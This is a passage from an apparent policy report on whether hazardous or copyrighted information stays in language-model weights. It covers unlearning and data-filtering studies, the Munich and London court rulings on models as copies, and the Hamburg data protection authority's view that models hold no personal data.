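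Like extraction, this test can prove that information is present but not that it is absent. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, the test might recover none of them. It also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it can't check whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

Two later studies show that suppressed knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. O'Brien and colleagues suppressed a model's biology knowledge with a method called circuit breaking, but the suppression quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that RMU lowered the WMDP biology score of Qwen3.5, a current open-weight model, from 83.2 to 44.1 percent. Routine fine-tuning on general instructions, with life-science material left out,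 brought the score back up to 78.3 percent. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models, so some could restore this kind of knowledge without noticing.

Newer unlearning methods still give uneven results. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested a refined version of RMU on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a single score from 0 to 1 that combined forgetting and general ability. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.43 for Mistral, but only from 0.30 to 0.33 for Qwen2.5. For Llama 3.1 it fell from 0.29 to zero, the score given when general ability is no better than guessing. These scores are based on question-answering, so even a good score doesn't show whether the knowledge was deleted or suppressed.

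### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Unlearning is difficult partly because a model uses the same weights for the unwanted subject as for everything else. Some researchers therefore try to concentrate knowledge of the subject in one part of the network, which they can then delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this during the original training. They reserve a small share of the weights for one subject and let text on that subject change only the reserved weights. When training ends, they set those weights to zero. They tested the method on a small model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove.

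They then measured how much further training on biology each model needed to match one that had learned the subject normally. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens, while the model with the deleted weights needed 92 million. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment needed 92 million. A model that still holds a subject in hidden form should relearn it faster than a model that never studied it, but the model with the deleted weights did not.

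Training with this method took about 6 percent more computation to reach the same level on other subjects. The method's main benefit is that it still works when some of the training text is sorted incorrectly. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialize in a subject, they also tend to absorb what the model learns from unlabeled documents on that subject.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several subjects at once. They built models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could switch each module on for approved users and off for everybody else. To measure what a model lacks on a subject, they calculate the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same level. A score of 1 means nothing is missing, while 0.6 means the model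 does as well as an ordinary one 60 percent of the way through training. Even a model that never saw the subject scores well above zero, because general language ability helps it predict text on any topic.

When the labels were accurate, switching off a module had about the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When the researchers removed half the labels, the modular model did better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.60 on the excluded subjects, compared with 0.85 for models trained on data filtered with the same incomplete labels. Roland and colleagues have not tested the method on models as large as the biggest commercial ones, and they do not know whether later fine-tuning would weaken the separation. They also warn that a clean split may be impossible where a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one.

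Both of these methods require training a new model. Jin and colleagues instead start from already trained models that contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They add new experts, train the model so that knowledge of the chosen subject moves into the new experts, and then delete those experts. Finally, they apply a light round of RMU to suppress what remains. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25 percent.

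| Model | Original | New experts deleted, RMU applied | Fine-tuned with the new experts, which were then deleted | Fine-tuned after the deletion | RMU alone, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 60.8 |

In every case, this method held up better than RMU alone. Putting the new experts back into Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 percent, so they must have contained much of the knowledge. Deleting the same number of other experts from Intern-S2 had almost no effect.

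Jin and colleagues emphasize the results for models that the developer fine-tunes before deleting the experts. But people who download the public version never receive those experts, so their fine-tuning is closer to the next column, where the scores are much higher. Before the final round of RMU, deleting the experts had left Qwen3.5 at 62.9 percent and Intern-S2 at 64.3 percent. Fine-tuning after the deletion returned them to nearly the same scores, 63.0 and 64.6 percent. This suggests that fine-tuning reversed RMU's suppression but not the deletion, although Gemma 4 did not follow the pattern. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so these figures do not show how much knowledge a deliberate attempt could restore.

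### Training without the material

The most direct way to keep a subject out of the weights is to leave it out of the training data. To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. All the models had the same design and used the same amount of training text, but for some of them the researchers filtered out documents related to biological threats. The filter first searched for suspicious terms. In some versions, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the total computation.

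To limit the effect of test-taking tricks, the researchers dropped WMDP questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second format, measuring the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the choices side by side. The strict filter in the table discarded every flagged document. The mixed filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier in the final stage.

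| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Mixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy test, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Proxy test, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the researchers scored the answers separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and general ability hardly changed. The multiple-choice result is less clear. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing and the filtered models scored 9 to 10 points above it, so about half of that advantage remained. The choices may still have contained clues, or the models may have learned some of the facts from the remaining text.

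Even the unfiltered model was weak, because the researchers stopped training it once it scored 50 percent on the full biology test. The results therefore don't establish how filtering would affect a leading model.

Filtering also proved much harder to reverse than suppression. It withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the excluded subject, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards in the comparison could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on the proxy test, as one would expect if the information is mostly absent, since unrelated text would not supply it.

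O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this offers. Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the text used to train the models, and anyone able to retrain a model could probably afford to continue for longer. They think finding good text to train on would be harder. Even the fairly harmless WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce.

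The filtered models did well, like the unfiltered one, when they didn't have to rely on their own knowledge. To test this, the researchers had another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 new questions based on scientific abstracts, and they supplied each question with the abstract that contained its answer. Filtering had removed specific facts but not the ability to read a scientific text and use it. Circuit breaking did interfere with this ability, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination of them withstood both retraining and supplied text.

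How much this matters depends on what is publicly available. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can find the answer with a search tool, its user often could too, so the model may add little. But a model that can combine and explain what it finds could still save the user a lot of work. For closed-weight models, the same result could be useful, because a company could keep sensitive facts in a separate library and open it only to trusted users.

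The researchers also added false documents about the subject, hoping the models would learn wrong answers. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised scores on the proxy test. The researchers suspect that the false documents still familiarized the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess.

Earlier studies that removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, filtering should work best for facts that few documents contain and that a model can't infer from the remaining text. The second condition matters because models can sometimes infer facts that were removed, as the city experiment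 shows.

It is uncertain whether filtering will work better or worse as models grow. Roland and colleagues found that larger models fell further behind on excluded subjects, up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn details that only specialist text provides. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same trend in models trained on protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at tasks involving such proteins, especially the larger models, but did not affect their performance on other proteins. However, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring unstated facts. Larger models may therefore lose more when specialist documents are missing but also reconstruct more from the documents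 that remain. The filtering experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so they do not show which effect is stronger at that scale.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by also training the model to predict the excluded text badly. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. At about 1 billion parameters, their model needed 20 times as much further training as a filtered one to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The method reduced performance on biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, much less than on medicine. However, the further training took only 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training.

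That figure is far below the 85 million tokens that a filtered model needed in the study by Shilov and colleagues. The two studies used different subjects, texts and model sizes, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how long a safeguard would last elsewhere. The comparisons within each study are more informative, and in both, RMU was much easier to reverse than the best method tested.

### What developers have disclosed about their own filtering

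*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. Shilov and colleagues cite 2025 publications by OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google as evidence that the practice is spreading. Roland and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, which found filtering highly effective at removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

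The companies have said much less about the filters used for the models they release. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the public statements available in 2025 and found that none explained precisely what or how much the company had removed, how it had done so, or how it had checked the result. Some of this secrecy may be justified, since a detailed list of removed documents would show an attacker what to read. But outsiders can learn very little about what a model's weights contain from a company's statement that it filtered the training data.

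How a developer filters its data matters because filters make many mistakes. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 percent of the unwanted documents only at a setting where 56 percent of the documents it flagged were harmless. A developer that wants to keep more of the useful science has to let more of the unwanted material through. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say that they filter biology data and end up with very different models.

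### What each kind of test can establish

The methods in this and the previous section support different claims about a model:

| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The weights encode a particular passage | The model may know the content in other words, or the test may have missed the passage |
| Question-answering | The model can supply the answer, unless the question gave it away | The model may hold the information but not reveal it |
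| Further training after unlearning | Knowledge that returns without being retaught was still in the weights | The information may be hidden in a way that this training does not reverse |
| Comparing models trained with and without the material | The removed documents caused the difference in scores | The model may infer facts from other documents or use text that a user supplies |

Comparing filtered and unfiltered models provides the best evidence that hazardous knowledge is absent, particularly if the filtered model also relearns the subject slowly. Even then, the evidence covers only the facts that the researchers tested. They cannot infer from a low score on a few hundred biology questions that a model contains nothing useful to an attacker, or from a high score that it contains a particular secret document.

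Comparing a model with a matching one that never saw the material is also the hardest test to carry out, because it requires the training data and enough money to train a second model. Someone who has only downloaded the weights can run extraction tests, ask the model questions and try training it further, but has no matching model to compare it with.

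## When copyright law treats a model as a copy

More than 100 pending lawsuits accuse AI companies of infringing copyright, according to Lemley and Cooper. Most challenge the copies that developers make when they collect and process training material, and a growing number concern the models' outputs. Courts and lawyers paid little attention to the weights themselves until November 2025, when courts in London and Munich ruled on them within a week of each other and reached opposite conclusions. The legal status of the weights is a separate question because a defense that covers training does not automatically cover the file a developer later distributes.

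### The US definition of a copy

The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device." A work is fixed if the object holds it stably enough for people to do this for more than a fleeting moment.

The phrase about machines goes back to a dispute over player pianos. In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a piano roll, a strip of punched paper that makes the piano play a tune, was not a copy of the song because people could not read the music from it. Congress reversed that result in the 1976 Act. A developer therefore can't defend itself by arguing that nobody can read a poem in a list of billions of numbers, because a compact disc counts as a copy even though nobody can read it directly.

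A weights file easily meets part of the Copyright Act's definition of a copy. The drive that stores it is a material object, and the numbers do not change once training ends. It is less clear whether the work itself is fixed on the drive. A disc plays the same song every time, but a model whose output is sampled at random may produce a memorized poem in three runs out of five, or in one out of a thousand. The Act sets no minimum probability. Lemley and Cooper write that copyright law has never before had to decide whether stored information that may or may not produce a work is a copy of it, and they find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful.

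Courts have dealt with a milder version of this problem. In *Stern v. Kaufman* (1982), a federal appeals court held that the sights and sounds of an arcade game were fixed in its memory chips. They varied with each player's moves, but the court reasoned that many of them recurred every time. The chips held every image in full, and the player affected only which ones appeared and when, whereas chance can determine whether a language model produces the text at all.

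The definition also requires that a machine can reproduce the work. A computer running the model can reproduce some texts, but the Act does not specify how much a person may have to contribute. Most of the academic dispute is about this.

Finally, the material reproduced must include enough protected expression. Courts first set aside facts, ideas and stock elements, in what Haviv and colleagues call a filtration analysis, and compare only what remains. They consider the importance of the passages taken as well as their share of the work. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted roughly 300 words from former President Ford's unpublished memoir of about 200,000 words, partly because those passages were among the most important in the book. A model that could reproduce only a fraction of one percent of a book might therefore still hold enough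 of it to infringe, depending on the passages.

### The EU reproduction right

EU copyright law defines an act of copying, not a type of object. The main provision is Article 2 of the 2001 InfoSoc Directive, which Szpunar (2026) quotes in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. Article 2 gives authors control over "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form" of all or part of a work. Maciej Szpunar is an Advocate General, a member of the EU's Court of Justice who proposes a solution to a case before the judges decide it.

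This wording is broader than the American definition because it has no separate requirement of fixation and includes temporary copies. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that even 11 consecutive words from a newspaper article could be a reproduction in part if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. That is less than a third of the researchers' usual minimum for memorization, so a model could show no memorization on their test and still hold extracts long enough to count as reproductions in EU law. At 11 words, though, it would be hard to distinguish stored text from a chance match.

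Dornis and Lucchi (2025) argue in *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* that training may involve acts of reproduction under Article 2. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal commentary site, treats the status of the finished model as a separate question. An exception in a 2019 directive complicates both issues by permitting people to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, defined there as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The exception fits training fairly well, since training is a search for patterns, but it fits less well if the finished weights still hold a whole song.

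### The case for treating memorized text as a copy

Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann argued in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025) that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. Their argument rests on a four-part definition of memorization, which Haviv and colleagues quote although they disagree with the argument. Under it, a model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece.

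The definition requires the text to come from the model, so a poem that the user pasted into the prompt does not count. The near-exact requirement excludes paraphrases and summaries, and "substantial portion" excludes stock phrases such as "once upon a time". The definition also requires a link to one particular document, so learning to write convincing sonnets does not by itself count as memorizing any of the sonnets the model learned from.

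Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that if a text meets all four conditions, the weights are a copy of it under the US Act, which defines a copy as a stable object from which a machine can reproduce the work. On their account, the model becomes a copy during training, when it memorizes the text, and a later output only reveals this. They also reject the comparison with a video recorder. A recorder holds no films when it leaves the factory and copies any broadcast equally well, whereas a model that has memorized a song reproduces that song far more readily than one that was not in its training data.

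The argument applies to one work at a time, so the same file can be a copy of one book and not of another. Llama 3.1 70B would be a copy of the first Harry Potter novel because it can produce nearly all of it, though J. K. Rowling is not suing Meta. It would probably not be a copy of *Sandman Slim*, whose author is suing.

Cooper's later article with Lemley is more cautious about what courts will do. They predict that courts will use a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in outputs. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law, but find it unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. They also disclose that Lemley used to represent the defendants in several of the main US cases, though he was not working for any clients as of July 2026.

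The two approaches can give different answers for the same book. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized much of *The Da Vinci Code*, but users could extract only a small part of it in a realistic number of tries. The functional test would not count the remaining memorized passages, but the four-part definition might, depending on what "possible to reconstruct" covers.

### Extraction effort and the encrypted file

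Haviv and colleagues base their objection on how courts treated earlier digital formats. Those courts cared more about whether people could retrieve the information than whether it was present. A PDF or MP3 file counts as a copy because standard software can turn it back into the work. An encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to contains just as much information but is arguably not a copy.

They compare extraction tests to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive, which takes special tools, effort and some prior knowledge of its contents. They also mention experiments that use brain scans to reconstruct the images people are looking at. The scans clearly contain information about the images, but few people would say the brain holds a copy of them. The reconstruction software also fills many of the gaps using its own training on other pictures. Similarly, the researchers who extracted passages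 of *The Great Gatsby* had to type in other passages from the book.

The comparison with encryption works well for weakly memorized text. If a passage is so improbable that nobody will ever see the model produce it, the information is present but inaccessible, like an encrypted file without a key.

The comparison works much less well for strongly memorized text, because the "key" is public. For the first Harry Potter novel, the key was only the opening few words, which anyone can find online. Such text is more like an encrypted file with the password printed on the label, which a court would have little trouble calling a copy.

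Those opening words contribute very little information, by a rough calculation. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token in a prompt can carry at most 17 bits, and a dozen tokens about 200. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries about one bit per letter, once predictable text is accounted for. At that rate, a novel of 400,000 characters contains about 400,000 bits, or about 2,000 times as much as the prompt. Nearly all of the novel must therefore have come from the weights.

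The objection about prior knowledge has more force against tests that supply half of every passage, because someone who needs the book to extract it gains nothing from the model. But this concerns the harm to the author more than what the file contains. The first 50 tokens of a passage do not contain the second 50, and tests on books published after training showed that a model that never saw the book cannot continue it from the same opening. The objection is strongest where the prompt does contain the answer, as Cooper argued about the detailed summaries that Liu and colleagues gave to commercial models.

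Encryption also shows a problem with any test based on retrieval. If somebody finds the lost key, the encrypted PDF becomes a copy even though the file has not changed. A functional test would have the same effect on weights. Longer prompts, for example, greatly increased how much of *Beloved* researchers could extract from the same model. A developer could therefore publish a file that is lawful under the test, only for a better prompting technique to make it an infringing copy later. Lawyers applying the comparison to security questions should also know that US export rules treat encrypted data separately.

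Haviv and colleagues also rely on American cases about who makes a copy. In *Cablevision*, customers recorded programs on a cable company's servers, and the court held that the customers made the recordings because they chose the programs and pressed the button. In *CoStar v. LoopNet*, another court held that someone who merely owns a machine that others use to make illegal copies is not directly liable. On this view, the user who prompts a model is responsible for the copy that appears in its output.

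These cases are more helpful on outputs than on weights. The cable company's servers held no recording of a program until a customer asked for one, but a model that has memorized a song holds it before any user asks for it. The US definition of a copy also doesn't depend on who made it. In reply, the developer can cite *Netcom*, a 1995 ruling that an internet provider was not directly liable for copies its system made automatically. No developer decides that its model should memorize a certain song, and few know which songs it has memorized. But developers choose to train on the songs, and they have ways to reduce memorization.

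According to Haviv and colleagues, the legal scholar Oren Bracha argues that the memorization theory considers only the physical side of copying, which lies outside the expressive domain that copyright protects. Other scholars contend that a purely technical reproduction communicates the work to nobody and so does not use it "as a work". This is a good argument for excusing the temporary copies that software makes while it analyzes text, but it is harder to apply to a model that reproduces lyrics for the public. It is also hard to reconcile with the US definition of a copy, which requires only that someone can perceive the work from the object, and with the common view that scanning a book makes a copy even if fair use then excuses it.

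Haviv and colleagues accept that a model can contain a copy. Their example is a nearest-neighbor algorithm, which classifies new items by comparing them with stored training examples, so its parameters are the training data. They call for a test that works like an ordinary PDF reader and does not use prior knowledge to reconstruct anything from fragments. The evidence in the Munich case came close to meeting that standard.

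### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

GEMA, a German society that licenses music on behalf of songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Rolf Zuckowski's birthday song "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training data and that their parameters only reflect what they learned from the training set as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts.

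On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on both points. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court compared this output with the lyrics in the training data and found that the songs were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Drawing on computer science research about memorization, it concluded that the models' parameters contained the lyrics in reproducible form.

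OpenAI's point about probabilities did not change the result. The court held that the words "by any means and in any form" in the EU directive cover new technologies such as language models. A work can be present in a form that people perceive only indirectly, with technical help, so the lyrics could be present in the file merely as probability values. Congress applied much the same reasoning to piano rolls.

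The text and data mining exception did not help OpenAI either. The court accepted that the exception covers copies a developer makes while preparing material for analysis. But a complete song that remains in the finished model does not serve that analysis, and it harms the songwriter's ability to earn money from the work. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because users had entered only simple prompts that did not steer the model toward particular wording.

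The judgment was not final when the court delivered it. It covers only nine songs, so it does not mean that GPT-4 is a copy of everything in its training data. Song lyrics are also an unusually easy case, because they are short and many websites repeat them word for word.

### The London ruling on photographs

A week earlier, on November 4, 2025, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability of training on millions of them without permission. During the trial, Getty dropped its claims about training, which had taken place outside the United Kingdom, and about the images the model produced. The remaining copyright claim concerned the weights, which people in Britain could download.

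British law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work. An article is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright, or if it was imported and making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it involved copying Getty's photographs. Getty did not argue that the finished weights contained the photographs.

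Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article need not be physical, so a downloadable file can qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must contain the work or have contained it at some point. The technical evidence was that the weights store patterns learned from images, not the images themselves. In paragraphs 599 and 600, the judge accepted that training on Getty's photographs altered the weights but found that the model had never stored or reproduced any of them. Copying on other computers during development did not make the resulting file a copy.

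The judge distinguished an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy while it briefly held data from a video game. On the evidence before the court, the model's weights had never held the copyrighted work, even briefly.

### Fact, law and medium

Lemley and Cooper describe the two rulings as opposite findings. The results are opposite, mostly because the claimants tried to prove different facts and so asked the courts different questions. GEMA set out to prove that its songs were in the weights and produced the lyrics as evidence. Getty accepted that its photographs were not in the weights and asked the judge to treat the file as a copy because of how Stability had made it. A judge who followed the London court's reasoning exactly could still find that a model is an infringing copy if a claimant proved that it stored a particular work.

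Differences between German and British law explain less of the split between the GEMA and Getty rulings. In Britain, copying includes storing a work in any medium by electronic means. This resembles the EU wording because both countries' rules had to comply with the same directive until Britain left the EU. The more important legal difference is territorial. GEMA could invoke the ordinary right to control reproduction in Germany, while Getty, having dropped its claim about training abroad, had to rely on rules designed for imported goods.

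The difference between text and images matters mainly because it affects how easily someone can prove memorization. A court can count the matching words in two sets of lyrics. Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of images, most of which probably appeared only a few times, so it was unlikely to have memorized any particular Getty photograph. But image models do memorize some pictures, and Haviv and colleagues cite studies in which carefully designed prompts produced close matches to specific training photographs, including their pose, lighting and framing. Getty's own experiments produced its trademark by imitating the style of its captions, and a watermark that appears on millions of images is repeated in much the same way as a popular lyric.

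A later case, about music, supports this reading. On July 31, 2026, the Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs from short descriptions. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court barred Suno from producing close imitations of six well-known German songs without permission. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that the company must also pay damages.

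According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again found that memorization in the model was a reproduction. It compared the weights to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which count as copies even though they discard some of the original. The court treated offering the model to the public as a further infringement, separate from the outputs. It also ruled on training that took place in the United States, which the London court had no occasion to do, and spent about 30 pages on the American doctrine of fair use. It found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around download restrictions and had no lawful access to them.

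| | *Getty v Stability AI* | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *GEMA v Suno* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court and date | London, November 4, 2025 | Munich, November 11, 2025 | Munich, July 31, 2026 |
| Works | Photographs | Lyrics of nine songs | Six songs |
| Did the claimant argue that the weights contained the works? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finding on the weights | Not an infringing copy | Contain copies of the lyrics | Contain copies of the songs |

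The Munich court's comparison of a model to an MP3 file is reasonable only for the few works that the model has memorized strongly, because anyone with standard software can play the whole song from an MP3 file.

### Appeals and the EU Court of Justice

Getty has appealed to the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable for infringement in the UK, according to *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, an analysis the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote in the week of the 2026 hearing. The appeal can't settle the issues of training and outputs, because Getty gave up those claims at trial, but it could change the meaning of "infringing copy". If the court accepted Getty's argument, a model could be an infringing copy because of how its developer trained it, even if the model had memorized nothing.

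The EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation would bind the German courts, has not yet ruled on weights. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian company that runs news websites complains that Google's chatbot Gemini reused its articles. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, stresses that the company does not claim copyright in the articles. The company relies on a related right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications.

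Szpunar's opinion of November 3, 2026, does not bind the judges. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advises the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles and because training is not an online use of them. He adds, for completeness, that the text and data mining exception generally permits developers to train on protected works. He discusses the trained model only within this hypothetical question and warns that some views on such matters are provisional. The judges began deliberating in November and could easily decide the case without saying whether weights can be copies.

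### US courts and the Copyright Office

Lemley and Cooper report that US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy. The early lawsuits claimed more broadly that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. A derivative work adapts an earlier one, as a film adapts a novel. Courts rejected this theory in *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Kadrey v. Meta* because training on a work does not by itself make the model an adaptation of it. Those rulings did not decide the narrower claim that a model contains a copy of a particular work it has memorized.

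The judge in *Andersen* let a version of that narrower claim go forward in 2024, after the artists rewrote their complaint to allege that Stable Diffusion contained their images in mathematical form. The judge held that a change of medium was no reason to dismiss the claim at that stage, but did not decide whether the images are in the weights, which the artists would still have to prove.

The main US decisions of 2025 dealt with training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, judges held that copying books to train language models was fair use, although the judge in *Kadrey* emphasized that the authors had presented too little evidence of market harm. The court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* rejected a fair use defense, mainly because Ross had used the material to build a competing legal research service.

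*Bartz* comes closest to addressing weights. Judge William Alsup assumed, without deciding, that the trained models retained compressed copies of the authors' books, and still found the training lawful. The authors had not alleged that users of Anthropic's service received infringing text. This suggests that fair use can excuse copies that stay inside a closed-weight model. It is much less clear that the same reasoning would protect a developer who publishes the weights, because anyone could then run the model without the service's filters.

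The US Copyright Office said in a May 2025 pre-publication report on AI training that copying a model's weights may infringe the reproduction right if the model has memorized substantial protected expression from a work. The report does not bind the courts, but the Office agrees with Cooper and Grimmelmann that whether a model counts as a copy depends on the particular model and work.

If a court finds that a model's weights infringe the copyright in a single book, the remedy could affect the whole file. The Copyright Act allows a judge to order the destruction of infringing copies, and research on unlearning shows that developers cannot reliably remove one book from a model's weights.

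### Facts and methods that copyright leaves free

If weights can be a copy of a song, a court could also find that they are a copy of a weapons report's wording. But such a report is rarely dangerous because of its wording, so these cases would rarely settle whether weights contain the hazardous information in dual-use material.

The US Copyright Act denies protection to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however an author describes it. The rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a Supreme Court case about a book that explained a new method of bookkeeping. The author's copyright covered the explanation but did not prevent readers from using the method. Likewise, copyright in a laboratory protocol lets its author stop others from reprinting the text, but anyone may follow the steps or describe them in other words.

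EU law draws a similar line. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarizes Szpunar's view that the press publishers' right protects an article's specific form of expression and not the facts it reports. Rijo recounts an example that Like Company gave the court, an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini may freely tell its users about the plan. It would risk infringing only if it had bypassed a technical barrier such as a paywall to reach the article, or if its answer reused the article's form of expression so recognizably that readers no longer needed the original.

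Copyright protection is especially weak for technical writing. Haviv and colleagues distinguish thick protection for works full of creative choices, such as novels, from thin protection for mainly factual works, where only literal or nearly literal copying infringes. A statement that can be worded in very few ways, such as a measurement or a formula, may get no protection. A court comparing a model's output with a sensitive report would therefore first set aside the quantities, materials and sequence of steps, which are the parts an export official would want to examine.

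The two kinds of law also differ on whether it matters where the information came from. Copyright forbids copying, so a person who independently writes the same sentence doesn't infringe. But if a model works out a dangerous fact from harmless documents, the fact is as useful to an attacker as if the model had memorized it. Fair use can excuse copying a novel when the use benefits the public and does little harm to the author's sales, but neither condition makes a controlled design less dangerous.

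US copyright does not protect even the wording of some of the most sensitive documents, because works that federal employees write as part of their jobs get no domestic copyright. A model that reproduced an entire classified report by government scientists word for word would infringe no US copyright.

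## When data protection law treats a model as holding personal data

Copyright does not protect facts, but data protection law covers facts about people, so European regulators have had to decide whether weights can hold facts as well as texts. The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not apply to anonymous information. A developer can therefore store, copy and sell the weights of a model that counts as anonymous without complying with the GDPR. If the weights hold personal data, the developer needs a legal basis for each of these steps.

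### Hamburg's case that weights store no personal data

In July 2024 the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg concluded that language models do not store personal data. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) bases this partly on how models process text. In its example, a model splits the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller lied") into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. None of these tokens refers to anyone, and "Mü" can also begin "Mühe", the German word for effort. According to the authority, the weights record only that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does in certain contexts, which is information about German rather than about Mia Müller.

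The authority then compares tokens with items that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these points to a particular person or to something that person owns. Tokens and the learned relationships between them do not, so the authority concludes that they do not "relate to" anyone, regardless of what a skilled attacker could extract from the model.

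As a fallback, the authority argues that extraction takes too much effort for the data to count as personal. Under the Court's case law, a person is not identifiable if identification would require illegal means or a disproportionate amount of time, cost and labor. The authority notes that attacks on models require expertise, that attackers need the original training data to distinguish a memorized fact from an invented one, and that getting around a developer's protections may be a crime in Germany. It discounts a study whose 25 million queries cost only $200, because this figure leaves out the researchers' time and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

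If the Hamburg data protection authority is right, a company does not process personal data merely by storing a language model on its server. People would have no right to make the developer erase information about them from the weights, though they could still demand corrections to what a chatbot says about them. The Danish data protection authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

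The argument about tokens would also imply that an ordinary text file holds no personal data, because its individual letters do not refer to anyone either. The information in a text file is in the order of the letters. In a model, it is in the probabilities assigned to each possible next token, which depend on all the preceding text and not just on the last token. If a model is asked where a certain person was born and gives the right town a probability of 0.95, its weights hold something more specific than a pattern of German spelling.

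Hamburg has a stronger argument when it rejects the comparison with encryption, since no key can restore a model's whole training set. But the GDPR protects single facts, even if the rest of the training set is lost.

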